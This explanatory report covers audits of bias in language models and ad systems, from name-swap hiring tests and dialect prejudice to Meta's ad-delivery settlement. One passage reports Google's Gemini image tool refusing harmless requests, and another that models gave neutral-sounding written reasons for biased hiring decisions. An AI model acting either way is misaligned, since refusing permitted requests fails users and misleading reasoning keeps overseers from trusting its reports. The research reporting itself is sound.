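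The premium changed in size and form from one model to the next. OpenAI's two models in the table ran on the same day, while the other three successors ran a year after the originals.

| Provider | Elite premium, original | Elite premium, successor | d, original | d, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
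| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

Mistral's premium fell in euros, but its standardized effect size (d) more than doubled because the successor's amounts varied much less. DeepSeek's change was the clearest. Among founders who got money, the elite premium fell from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in the share of founders funded grew from 7 percentage points to 33. Given the overall funding rates, the original model must have funded about 62% of elite founders and 56% of the others, and its successor about 91% and 57%. The ratio of the others' rate to the elite rate fell from 0.89 to 0.63. If the four-fifths rule applied to education, the original would pass and the successor would fail, but an audit of the amounts alone would show an improvement.

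### How much notice customers get

Facchini uses the term "temporal validity" for the period during which an audit result still describes the system behind a model name. The provider largely controls when that period ends, because it can replace the model or change how it serves it, for instance by adding a new safety filter. Facchini compared the notice that providers promise for generally available models with what happened to the models in the study.

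| Provider or host | Stated notice of retirement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for the 2025 model |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still in service |
| Together AI, host of DeepSeek | 2 to 3 weeks | Removal date only |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts Facchini read guarantees a stable model, and the promises of notice are in documentation that the provider can edit. From 8 October 2026, Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the switch in a changelog, but a customer could not detect it from the model's responses. Yet New York City accepts one bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

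### Three proposals and their costs

Facchini first proposes auditing a class of models rather than one model, arguing that a bias shared by the whole class will outlast any single model. It is unclear what counts as a class, because Facchini uses the word both for the models of five competing providers and for the successive models of one provider, and these would require different audits.

The evidence that a bias lasts is also narrower than the proposal needs. Facchini chose the elite premium partly because the study needed an effect that was present in all the models, so its persistence is weak evidence that other biases last. GPT-4.1's premium for French names, for example, may have vanished within a year. A regulator could use a class audit to predict that the next model will have an elite premium, but not to predict its size. In the October runs, the premium on the original pitch ranged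 from 0.17 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.88 for Claude Fable 5.1, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no premium on a climate-technology pitch.

The second proposal is to label every response with the model version that produced it. This would be easy and would have exposed Google's redirection at once. But it would not have caught the change in Claude Fable 5.1, whose responses carried the same version name in both months. Facchini therefore also wants a fingerprint that changes when the provider alters how it serves the model. OpenAI's documentation mentions such alterations a few times a year, and most of them may have no effect on fairness. Customers would also have to trust the provider's record, which would not protect them against a company that deliberately changes a model after an audit.

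The third proposal is to repeat the audit whenever the model changes, instead of once a year. Calls to the model are probably a small part of the cost, since each prompt is short. But experts have to design the test for a particular use, check the results and report them, and a small employer might have to pay for this several times a year. If every update required an expensive audit, providers might also delay useful updates, such as the one that raised Google's accuracy on spoken digits by 24 points.

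Repeated audits would also raise false alarms. If an auditor checks nine independent effects at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^9, or 37%. Correcting for this makes real changes harder to detect. With 36 names and the correction, Facchini's design could reliably detect only changes of at least 0.23 in the elite premium, more than twice the change observed in GPT-4.1. Adding names would help much more than making more calls with the same names.

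The deployer could save money by running a small, fixed set of test cases every week and paying for a full audit only when the results change more than usual. It could also run a model with published weights on its own computers, where nobody else can change it. The deployer would then have to install any improvements itself, and a new camera or a new group of applicants could still make the old test result wrong.

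## Language models: names, dialect and stereotypes

Facchini's start-up audit was a correspondence test, an experiment that sends applications or prompts differing only in a signal of group membership. Economists used the method on employers long before anyone tried it on language models. In the early 2000s, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. About 6.5% of the résumés with distinctively Black names got a callback, and the callback rate was 50% higher for those with distinctively white names, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points after allowing for differences between employers and occupations.

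A language model is easier to test for name bias than an employer is. An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so economists have to vary the résumés and average over many of them. A model called through an API normally keeps no memory of earlier calls, so a tester can give it the same résumé under every name.

### From a name swap to a real decision

The argument from such a test to a conclusion about hiring has four premises:

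1. The texts are identical except for the name.
2. The name signals which group the person belongs to.
3. The model's outputs differ between names.
4. The model would respond to names in the same way in real use.

If all four hold, real decisions would differ between groups. The test itself measures only the outputs, so the other premises need separate evidence.

Swapping the name on a résumé can change more than the applicant's apparent race or sex. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar they are. They put different names on the same 554 résumés and compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. For each job description, they selected the most similar 10% of résumés, then checked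 whether one group was significantly over-represented. They ran one test for each combination of model and occupation, 27 in total.

White names were favoured over Black names in 85.1% of the tests, and Black names over white in 8.6%. Men's names did better than women's in 51.9% of the tests and worse in 11.1%. When only men's names were compared, white names were favoured in all 27 tests.

These are percentages of tests, not of applicants, so they don't show how much worse a Black applicant's chances were. The race figures can't be exact shares of 27 tests, since 8.6% of 27 is 2.3. The direction of the result depended on how common the names were. The white names in the main experiment appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, to mirror the ratio of white to Black people in the US. When Wilson and Caliskan used white names that were as common as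 the Black ones, 51.9% of the tests favored Black names and only 22.2% favored white names.

Much of the original gap may therefore reflect how familiar a name is. Even the matched comparison is imperfect, because the lists include Kenya, Virginia, May and Hope, and counts of those words also include uses that refer to the places, the month and the ordinary noun.

Models also read text in pieces, and they tend to split rarer names into more of them. In the pool of 60 names in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), 16 of the 18 Black names were split into more than one piece, compared with 8 of the 18 white names. One check is to replace "Emily" first with "Lakisha" and then with an invented name such as "Zephyrox". If the score changes by the same amount both times, the cause is probably the name's unfamiliarity rather than race.

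Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that a name also conveys education, income and citizenship. It can suggest age and religion too. For example, Wilson and Caliskan's names for Black men include Abdul, which can suggest that the man is Muslim.

If a model marks Lakisha down because it associates her name with poverty, she still loses the interview. But the cause determines who else is affected. A Black applicant called Daniel might avoid the penalty, while a white applicant with a working-class name might not. A tester could separate the effects of race and class by using several names of each class within each race.

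Testers also tend to choose names strongly associated with one group. Wilson and Caliskan took the 20 most distinctive Black men's names in their database. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) placed 200 names in short biographies for models to label, and chose the names partly by how strongly a language model linked them to one ethnic group. A gap measured with such names is probably larger than the gap for a typical member of the group.

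Gao and colleagues ran one of the largest tests of hiring decisions. They made four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 US job adverts. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a Black name and the other a white name. Each of 14 models had to say "yes" or "no" to interviewing each applicant.

Only pairs that get different answers reveal an effect of the name. If b is the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant gets a yes, c the number in which only the Black-named applicant does, and n the number of pairs, then

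gap = (b − c) / n

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the applicant with the white name got the favourable answer in 953 of the 24,024 pairs, and only the other applicant did in 443. That is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. If names had no effect, the two counts would be about equal, and this difference is far too large to be due to chance. Still, the two applicants got the same answer in 94% of pairs.

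How much a gap matters depends on the overall selection rate. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the callback rate for Black names was about 3 points lower than the rate for white names and about two-thirds as high, well below the four-fifths threshold. If a model selected 50% of one group and 47% of another, the gap would also be 3 points, but the ratio would be 0.94.

A test for bias also has to compare groups with each other. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one Gemini model rated an underqualified résumé lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. A tester who compared only Black names with the nameless résumé would have mistaken a penalty shared by all three groups for racial bias.

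The last premise, that test results carry over to real use, is the hardest to defend. An employer's system may include a long job description, company instructions and a limit on how many people to accept, and a human may review its output. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such details matter. Leading models showed little bias when given short prompts that included a warning against discrimination. When the researchers kept the warning but added a company's name, its location and text about its culture from its public careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. Any bias that appeared favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

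A stricter standard could matter because a slight preference changes few decisions when nearly everyone passes. If candidates' scores follow a bell curve, adding a tenth of a standard deviation to one group's scores raises its acceptance rate by about 0.5 percentage points when the model accepts 98% of people, but by 4 points when it accepts half. Karvonen and Marks did not establish whether this explains their result. Their test was still a simulation, with résumés from a public collection, so it is better evidence that short prompts give misleading results than of what any employer's system does. Few researchers can obtain records of real applications, though one study covers four million.

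### Why the studies disagree

Newer models often favour the groups that employers have historically discriminated against. In Gao and colleagues' test, none of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and seven of those results remained significant after a correction for testing many models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for sex bias favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

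*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) summarises two other experiments with similar results. Rozado found that nearly all of the 22 models tested preferred women across 70 professions. JobFair, a test that used real anonymised résumés, found that seven of ten models showed significant bias against men in at least one industry.

Keita and colleagues reported the opposite in November 2026. They turned 2,484 anonymised résumés into 12 versions each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%. With GPT-4o-mini as the ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

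The men's and women's résumés also differed in their adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Keita and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on 300 résumés with the same descriptions in both versions. Changing only the name, title and pronouns still raised the men's estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap.

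| Study | Models | Task | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three embedding models | Rank résumés | Usually white and male; Black when names were equally common |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Yes or no to an interview | White and male |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 newer models | Yes or no to an interview | Black and female, or none |
| Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and others | Interview decision with company details | Black and female |
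| Keita and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and others | Estimate a salary | Male |

These results can all be correct. A model might select more women for interviews and also predict lower pay for them, perhaps because women earn less in its training data. Asking a model for a salary figure calls for a prediction about the world, whereas asking it whom to interview looks more like a request for a fair decision.

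Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in the later stages of training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. This is plausible, but their experiment did not vary training, and their evidence for the older pattern comes from a single model. JobFair found GPT-3.5 biased against men in every industry it tested, while Gao and colleagues found GPT-3.5-turbo biased in favour of men, so the age of the model can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues also suggest that OpenAI's models have moved towards neutrality, since GPT-5.4-mini showed no gap on race or sex. But two recent models from other developers favoured Black names, GLM-5.1 by 1.60 points and Qwen3.5 by 1.04.

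The wording of a job advert can also matter. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play job-seekers and rate their interest in adverts from 1 to 10. When the adverts used subtly exclusionary wording, the models gave the lowest ratings when playing Black job-seekers, about 6.8 for both sexes. Ratings for men and women of the same race differed by at most 0.16 points. The test measures how models simulate applicants, not how they select them, but a company that uses a model to draft or test its adverts could be affected.

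A preference for Black or female candidates is still unequal treatment, and a white or male applicant who loses an interview because of it has a real complaint. The reversal also makes the bias harder to fix, because pushing every model towards women would worsen it in the many models that already prefer them.

Karvonen and Marks tried a correction that isn't set to favor either group. They averaged a model's internal activity over texts about each of two groups and treated the difference between the averages as the model's representation of race or sex. While the model judged candidates, they moved its activity along that line to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps between groups usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. An employer with only API access can't apply the method.

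Hiring tests have not kept up with the models people use. The newest model in Gao and colleagues' comparison dates from April 2026, and their setup turned off reasoning in the newer OpenAI models. Keita and colleagues published later but used older models. Facchini's October 2026 tests are more current, but they concern funding for start-ups rather than jobs.

### Dialect can signal race without a name

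Removing names from applications would not remove every sign of group membership. Karvonen and Marks found that models also responded to a line mentioning Morehouse College or Howard University, whose students are mostly Black. They found too that the models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding grounds for the biased decisions.

The dialect a person writes in can have a similar effect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted an experiment in which listeners judge speakers of two dialects. They gave 12 models tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in standard American English, without mentioning race. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They then measured how likely each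 model was to continue a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" with words like "intelligent" or "lazy".

When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 most strongly associated them with the words "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For people who wrote in African American English, its top words were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, the associations with the dialect were more negative than any that researchers had recorded in surveys of Americans since 1933.

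The models also matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal trials in which the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models chose to convict for 68.7% of texts in African American English and 62.1% of texts in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose a death sentence over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

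Courts don't decide guilt from a tweet about a dream, and the models had to pick an outcome however little they knew, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a model would behave with a real case file. The stronger finding is that a model can describe a group very positively and still judge its members negatively when it has only their writing. This could matter when a model reads a cover letter or a written complaint.

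Translating dialect into standard English can also change non-standard spelling, such as "cus" for "because", and an employer could reasonably prefer standard spelling in a formal letter. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a general bias against dialects or non-standard text explained the results, and found that it did not adequately account for them. Single features of African American English, such as "finna" for "about to", also triggered the stereotypes, though some did so much more strongly than others.

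Larger models understood the dialect better but showed stronger prejudice against it. Training on human feedback greatly improved models' open statements about African Americans but did not significantly change their associations with the dialect, so the gap between the two widened. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so the results may not apply to models in late 2026. The study covered only written dialect, not spoken accents.

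### OpenAI's study of names in ChatGPT

Most people use chatbots to get help for themselves, not to decide whom to hire. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) studied whether ChatGPT treats users differently based on their names, which it can learn in one conversation and remember in later ones. They took the opening messages of real chats and generated new responses as if the user had a different name. The study covered six models, two sexes, four racial or ethnic groups and 66 common tasks.

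A language model compared the responses and judged whether a difference reinforced a harmful stereotype. In one example, a user asks for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If Mary gets classroom activities and John gets circuits, the pair fits a stereotype. Because a chatbot's answers vary by chance, the opposite will also happen sometimes, so the researchers subtracted one rate from the other:

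net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that reverse it

A net rate of 1% could mean that 1% of answers fit a stereotype and 0% reverse it, or that 11% fit it and 10% reverse it. The net rate measures the difference between the two, not how many users receive a stereotyped answer.

For sex, the net rate was below 0.1% across ordinary English prompts. It was highest for open-ended tasks. The rate exceeded 2% when users asked GPT-3.5-turbo to write a story, while every other model stayed below 1% on every task. The study found no significant difference between groups in the accuracy or clarity of responses. In the four models compared before and after the final stages of training, the bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards.

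The use of real chats is a major strength, since most bias tests consist of questions nobody would normally ask. But outsiders can't rerun the study because the conversations are private. Human raters agreed closely with the language model's judgements about sex but less closely about race, so the low figures for racial stereotypes are less certain. The 66 tasks cover only about a third of prompts.

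The design also can't detect unfairness that comes from how users write, because it changed the name but kept each message the same. A user with a different background might have asked the question in another dialect, and Hofmann and colleagues' results suggest that dialect could matter more than the name.

### Stereotypes in stories

An unequal decision denies a particular person a job or a loan. A stereotyped portrayal may not harm any identifiable person, but it can spread a false or demeaning picture of a group when millions of people read the output. These harms need different tests. A hiring test compares outcomes for matched people, while a test of portrayal looks for patterns across many texts, because a single story about a female secretary is not evidence of bias.

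Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, looked for such patterns in more than 650,000 stories. Most of the team works at Giskard, which sells AI testing and benefits if existing tests look inadequate, but the data and code are public for others to check. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as a low income, and a situation, such as a job interview. The model filled in the rest. The 79 attributes and 36 situations gave 2,844 combinations, and each of 23 models wrote one story per combination in each of ten languages. Three other models then extracted the character's age, religion, job and other traits from each story.

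The researchers kept an association if it was statistically significant and its lift was at least 2, where

lift = share of characters with trait B among those given trait A / share with trait B among all characters

Non-binary characters worked in the arts 2.9 times as often as characters in general, a lift of 2.9. A high lift can make a rare trait look common. In 12 models, characters in business, finance or law were 8.8 times as likely to be Jewish as characters in general. If 1% of all characters were Jewish, 8.8% of the characters in those jobs would be.

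The analysis found 1,580 associations, many of them harmless, such as older characters being retired. About eight people from a UK panel of 247 rated each association from 1 to 5 for how far it reinforced a harmful stereotype. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4. Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Larger and more capable models did no better.

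The threshold for harm, a median rating of 4, requires only about half the raters to choose 4 or 5, so an association can meet it with a much lower average. On the project's website, Le Jeune and colleagues list the link between rural characters and retirement as harmful with a rating of only 2.9, presumably the average. British raters judged even the associations from stories in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, which readers of those languages might see differently. Without comparable stories from human writers, the study can't show whether the models stereotype more than people do.

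Even so, the results show a weakness in tests that ask models to recognise stereotypes. The study cites a score of 99.7% for Claude Opus on BBQ, a widely used multiple-choice test of bias, yet the Claude models wrote stereotyped stories. The models also produced associations that they themselves rated as harmful. Their ratings broadly agreed with the human ratings, though they tended to underrate the harm of stereotypes about religion, immigration, education and income, and overrate the harm of those about gender.

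The harmful associations that a model produced also depended heavily on the language, with about half appearing in no more than two of the ten languages. In English, for example, models often portrayed Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. A company that tests only in English could therefore miss many of the harmful associations that users see in other languages.

Telling the models to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations. Asking them for diverse and inclusive characters had no clear benefit.

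### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

Google's image generator showed how a request for diversity can fail. In February 2024, about three weeks after Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people, users were sharing its images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini also appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Google paused the feature on 22 February, as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*.

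Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, acknowledged in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that some images were "inaccurate or even offensive". Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes the two causes he gave. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, but this "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

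The two faults call for different tests. If a system draws a Black family on request but refuses to draw a white one, swapping the group named in the request will expose the fault. The soldiers are harder to test because the right mix of races depends on the request. A request for "a nurse" leaves race and sex open, so a varied set of pictures is reasonable, but a request for a German soldier in 1943 gives a historical setting that largely determines both. A system that applied the same mix of races to the two requests would treat them alike and still be wrong about the soldier.

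Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, used the Gemini case to argue that fairness tests neglect cases where the correct answer depends on the group. They reviewed 37 earlier tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded a model for treating all groups the same. US law, for example, has required men but not women to register for the military draft. An employer with a rule against headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

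Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. Their two scores are

DiffAware = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

CtxtAware = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where none was called for)

Suppose a model correctly distinguishes the groups in 600 of the 1,000 questions that require it, and wrongly distinguishes them in 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its DiffAware score is 0.6 and its CtxtAware score is 600 / 800, or 0.75. A model that always answered "no difference" would pass any test based on swapping groups but would have a DiffAware score of zero.

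Of the ten models in the study, Google's Gemma-2 9b and OpenAI's GPT-4o did best on older fairness tests, scoring between 0.95 and 1, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new questions. More capable models scored better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Prompts that told the models to avoid bias usually lowered DiffAware scores, even on matters of fact. One model correctly identified an occupation in which women were over-represented, but answered that there was no difference when told to be fair.

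The models may have the knowledge but fail to use it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models default to equal treatment because it is an easier rule to apply. They had ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, first decide whether group differences mattered to a question and then answer it. Across four sets of questions, this method produced the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. For GPT-5.6-Luna and GLM-5.1, showing the model a pair of solved examples also worked well.

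A model could raise its DiffAware score by reporting differences everywhere, so a higher score is not always an improvement. Wang and colleagues found that prompts encouraging models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, even giving a model the correct answer to the first step did not always improve its final decision.

Some of the questions also have no agreed answer. One asks whether there should be an effort to increase the share of Black Americans among university teachers, and the test marks "no effort is needed for either group" as wrong. Many people would defend that answer, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users may reject the values behind such questions. They therefore advise against averaging scores across the sets. A model may score low on the question about teachers only because its answers don't match the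 values of the people who wrote the test, whereas a low score on the legal questions means that it gets the law wrong.

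## Advertising systems: who is shown which advert

An advertising system influences who hears about a job, before hiring software evaluates the people who apply. The people it leaves out can't complain, because they don't know there was an advert.

### From advertiser to viewer

The advertiser first chooses who may see the advert, which is called targeting. The target could be every adult in a city or a list of named people. Each time the app has space to show one of these people an advert, the platform runs an auction among the adverts aimed at that person. Most advertisers set a budget and let the platform bid for them.

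The highest bid does not always win, because the platform also predicts how likely the person is to respond. On Facebook and Meta's other platforms, the winner is the advert with the highest total value:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click.

Suppose an employer targets every adult in a city and bids $1 per click. The platform predicts that 2.0% of men and 1.6% of women will click. Ignoring the quality score, the advert is worth 2.0 cents in an auction to reach a man and 1.6 cents in an auction to reach a woman. If the best rival advert is equally likely to be worth anything between 1 and 3 cents, the employer wins 50% of the auctions for men and 30% of those for women. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women online, 500 men and 300 women see the advert, so the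 audience is 62.5% male even though the employer targeted everyone. The auction also widens the difference between the groups, since women are predicted to be 80% as likely as men to click but are only 60% as likely to see the advert.

Prices can have the same effect even when the predictions don't differ. Suppose the platform predicts a 2.0% click rate for both sexes, but shops pay extra to reach women, so the best rival advert is worth between 1.4 and 3.4 cents in an auction for a woman. The employer again wins only 30% of those auctions. A tester therefore has to hold the competition constant to measure the effect of the predictions.

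### Arrest adverts on Google

In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) studied whose names attracted damaging adverts, rather than who saw them. Sweeney searched for the full names of 2,184 real people on Google.com and on Reuters.com, where Google also supplied the adverts. All had first names typical of either Black or white Americans. Many searches returned adverts from Instant Checkmate, a seller of public records, with text such as "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?", although the company had no arrest record for anyone of that name.

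On Reuters.com, the word "arrest" appeared in 291 of the 488 Instant Checkmate adverts for Black names (60%) and in 308 of the 638 for white names (48%). On Google.com, 92% of Instant Checkmate's adverts for Black names and 80% of those for white names suggested an arrest. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

The cause is less clear. An advertiser could give Google several texts for the same name. Google's system showed them equally often at first, then favoured the text that got the most clicks. Instant Checkmate told Sweeney that it assigned texts by last name, not first name. If so, people may have clicked on the arrest text more often when the name sounded Black, and the system may have learned from those clicks. But Sweeney had no click data to test this, and the 2012 searches mostly captured one advertiser's campaign.

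### Buying adverts to test Facebook

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, examined the cause more directly by buying adverts themselves, spending more than $8,500 on Facebook. To test the effect of an advert's content, they ran different adverts at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so that all the adverts faced the same competition from other advertisers and the same mix of people online.

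Facebook told advertisers the sex of an advert's viewers but not their race. To estimate race, the researchers took North Carolina voter records, which list it, and uploaded the records of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They could then infer viewers' probable race from Facebook's report of where people saw the advert. They could not do this for the about 10% of deliveries that were outside the chosen areas.

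Researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five different pictures. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. Housing adverts showed little skew by sex, but their audiences ranged from 51% to 72% Black.

The evidence on race is stronger for housing adverts than for job adverts. Ali and colleagues ran each housing advert twice, swapping the areas from which they drew Black and white voters, so that a regional preference for cheap houses would not be mistaken for a racial difference. They did not do this for the job adverts. The figures for sex don't have this problem because they came directly from Facebook.

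Skew shows in the differences between adverts' audiences, rather than in how far any one audience is from an even split. Even a plain advert that only linked to Google reached an audience that was about 72% Black, although the uploaded lists were balanced.

An advertiser's budget also affected who saw its advert. When the researchers ran one advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50, its audience was more than 55% male at the lowest budgets and less than 45% male at the highest. This fits the idea that women cost more to reach, so an advertiser with a small budget loses more of the auctions for them.

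### Similar jobs, different audiences

Facebook could respond to the lumber result by arguing that more men than women in the audience may have been qualified for lumber work, and that the system may simply have been showing the adverts to qualified people. US law lets employers prefer applicants with qualifications that a job really requires.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested whether an advertising system goes only by qualifications when it chooses who sees a job advert. They ran pairs of adverts for jobs that needed similar qualifications, at companies that employed different shares of men and women. For example, Domino's and Instacart both wanted delivery drivers, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. If the system went only by qualifications, it would show both adverts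 to audiences with the same share of women.

| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's | Instacart |
| Software engineer | Nvidia | Netflix |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive | Reeds Jewelers |

Each pair of adverts ran on Facebook and LinkedIn, with three different audiences on each. On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant difference, in the same direction as in the existing workforces. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine showed no significant difference, and the ninth was barely significant, which could easily be a false positive given nine tests.

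The LinkedIn result does not prove that LinkedIn's system is neutral. LinkedIn did not report viewers' sex, so the researchers inferred it from location, but LinkedIn hid the location of 31% to 43% of viewers. With the viewers who remained, the researchers would usually have missed a gap of less than about 6 percentage points.

For these adverts, Imana and colleagues asked Facebook to find people likely to apply. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps shrank, but at least two of the three comparisons for each job remained significant. An advertiser's choice of goal can therefore add to the skew but does not fully account for it.

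The paired design controls for qualifications but not for interest. Women might prefer delivering groceries to delivering pizza, and click on adverts accordingly. Facebook could therefore still attribute a gender difference in who is shown each advert to users' interests, though no longer to their qualifications.

### The US housing case

In 2019 the US housing department accused Facebook of housing discrimination, and the company replied that there was "no evidence" that its delivery system contributed. That year it settled several lawsuits by removing options to target housing, job and credit adverts by age, sex or postcode. These limits cannot prevent skew that arises after targeting. Ali and colleagues point out that they may even increase it, because a broader target audience gives the platform more choice over who sees an advert.

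The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022, alleging that its algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics when choosing who received housing adverts. A court approved a settlement six days later, so no judge ruled on the allegation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. It also agreed to stop targeting housing adverts with a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing audience, and to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

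VRS compares the people who see an advert with the people who could have seen it. Meta calculates each group's share of the eligible audience, giving more weight to people who saw more adverts of any kind in the past 30 days. It then calculates each group's share of the times the advert appeared, called impressions. The settlement's measure of the difference, which is unrelated to variance in statistics, is

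variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience but men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. While the advert runs, VRS raises or lowers Meta's bids to bring the shares closer together. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

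The targets set the share of housing adverts that must stay within each limit.

| Limit on variance | Adverts with at least 300 impressions | Adverts with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

The 10% limit is loose. In the example above, men receive two-thirds as many impressions as women, which would fail the four-fifths rule if it applied to adverts. The limit is even looser for small groups. If Black users made up 8% of the eligible audience and received no impressions, the variance would be only 8%.

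Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) identify further gaps in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. An advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times is measured as having no variance by sex. The targets also count every advert equally, however many impressions it receives. In a sample of about 33,000 political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions, so Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected, though there is no evidence that it does so.

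The consulting firm Guidehouse confirmed that Meta met the targets from January to April 2023. Its next four reports reached the same conclusion, with the last covering the period up to August 2024. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the government's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the results from tables that Meta supplied, but it ran no adverts of its own and could do little to check whether the tables were accurate. Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

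### An independent test of the remedy

Imana, Shen and colleagues tested VRS from outside the company by running the same advert with and without it. They used adverts for products such as hair care, golf and insurance, and turned VRS on by labelling them as housing adverts. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it.

This result follows partly from the method. The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the adverts that used VRS, which were therefore bound to look close to the target on average. The raw shares are more convincing. Without VRS, the audience for the hair-care advert was 60–65% Black, and with the housing label it was 43–44% Black.

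In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta promised to extend VRS from housing to job and credit adverts, which the settlement did not require. When the researchers labelled the hair-care advert as a job or credit advert, its audience was 55–60% Black, much closer to the result without VRS. The test covered only one advert and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied a weaker correction where it had no binding target.

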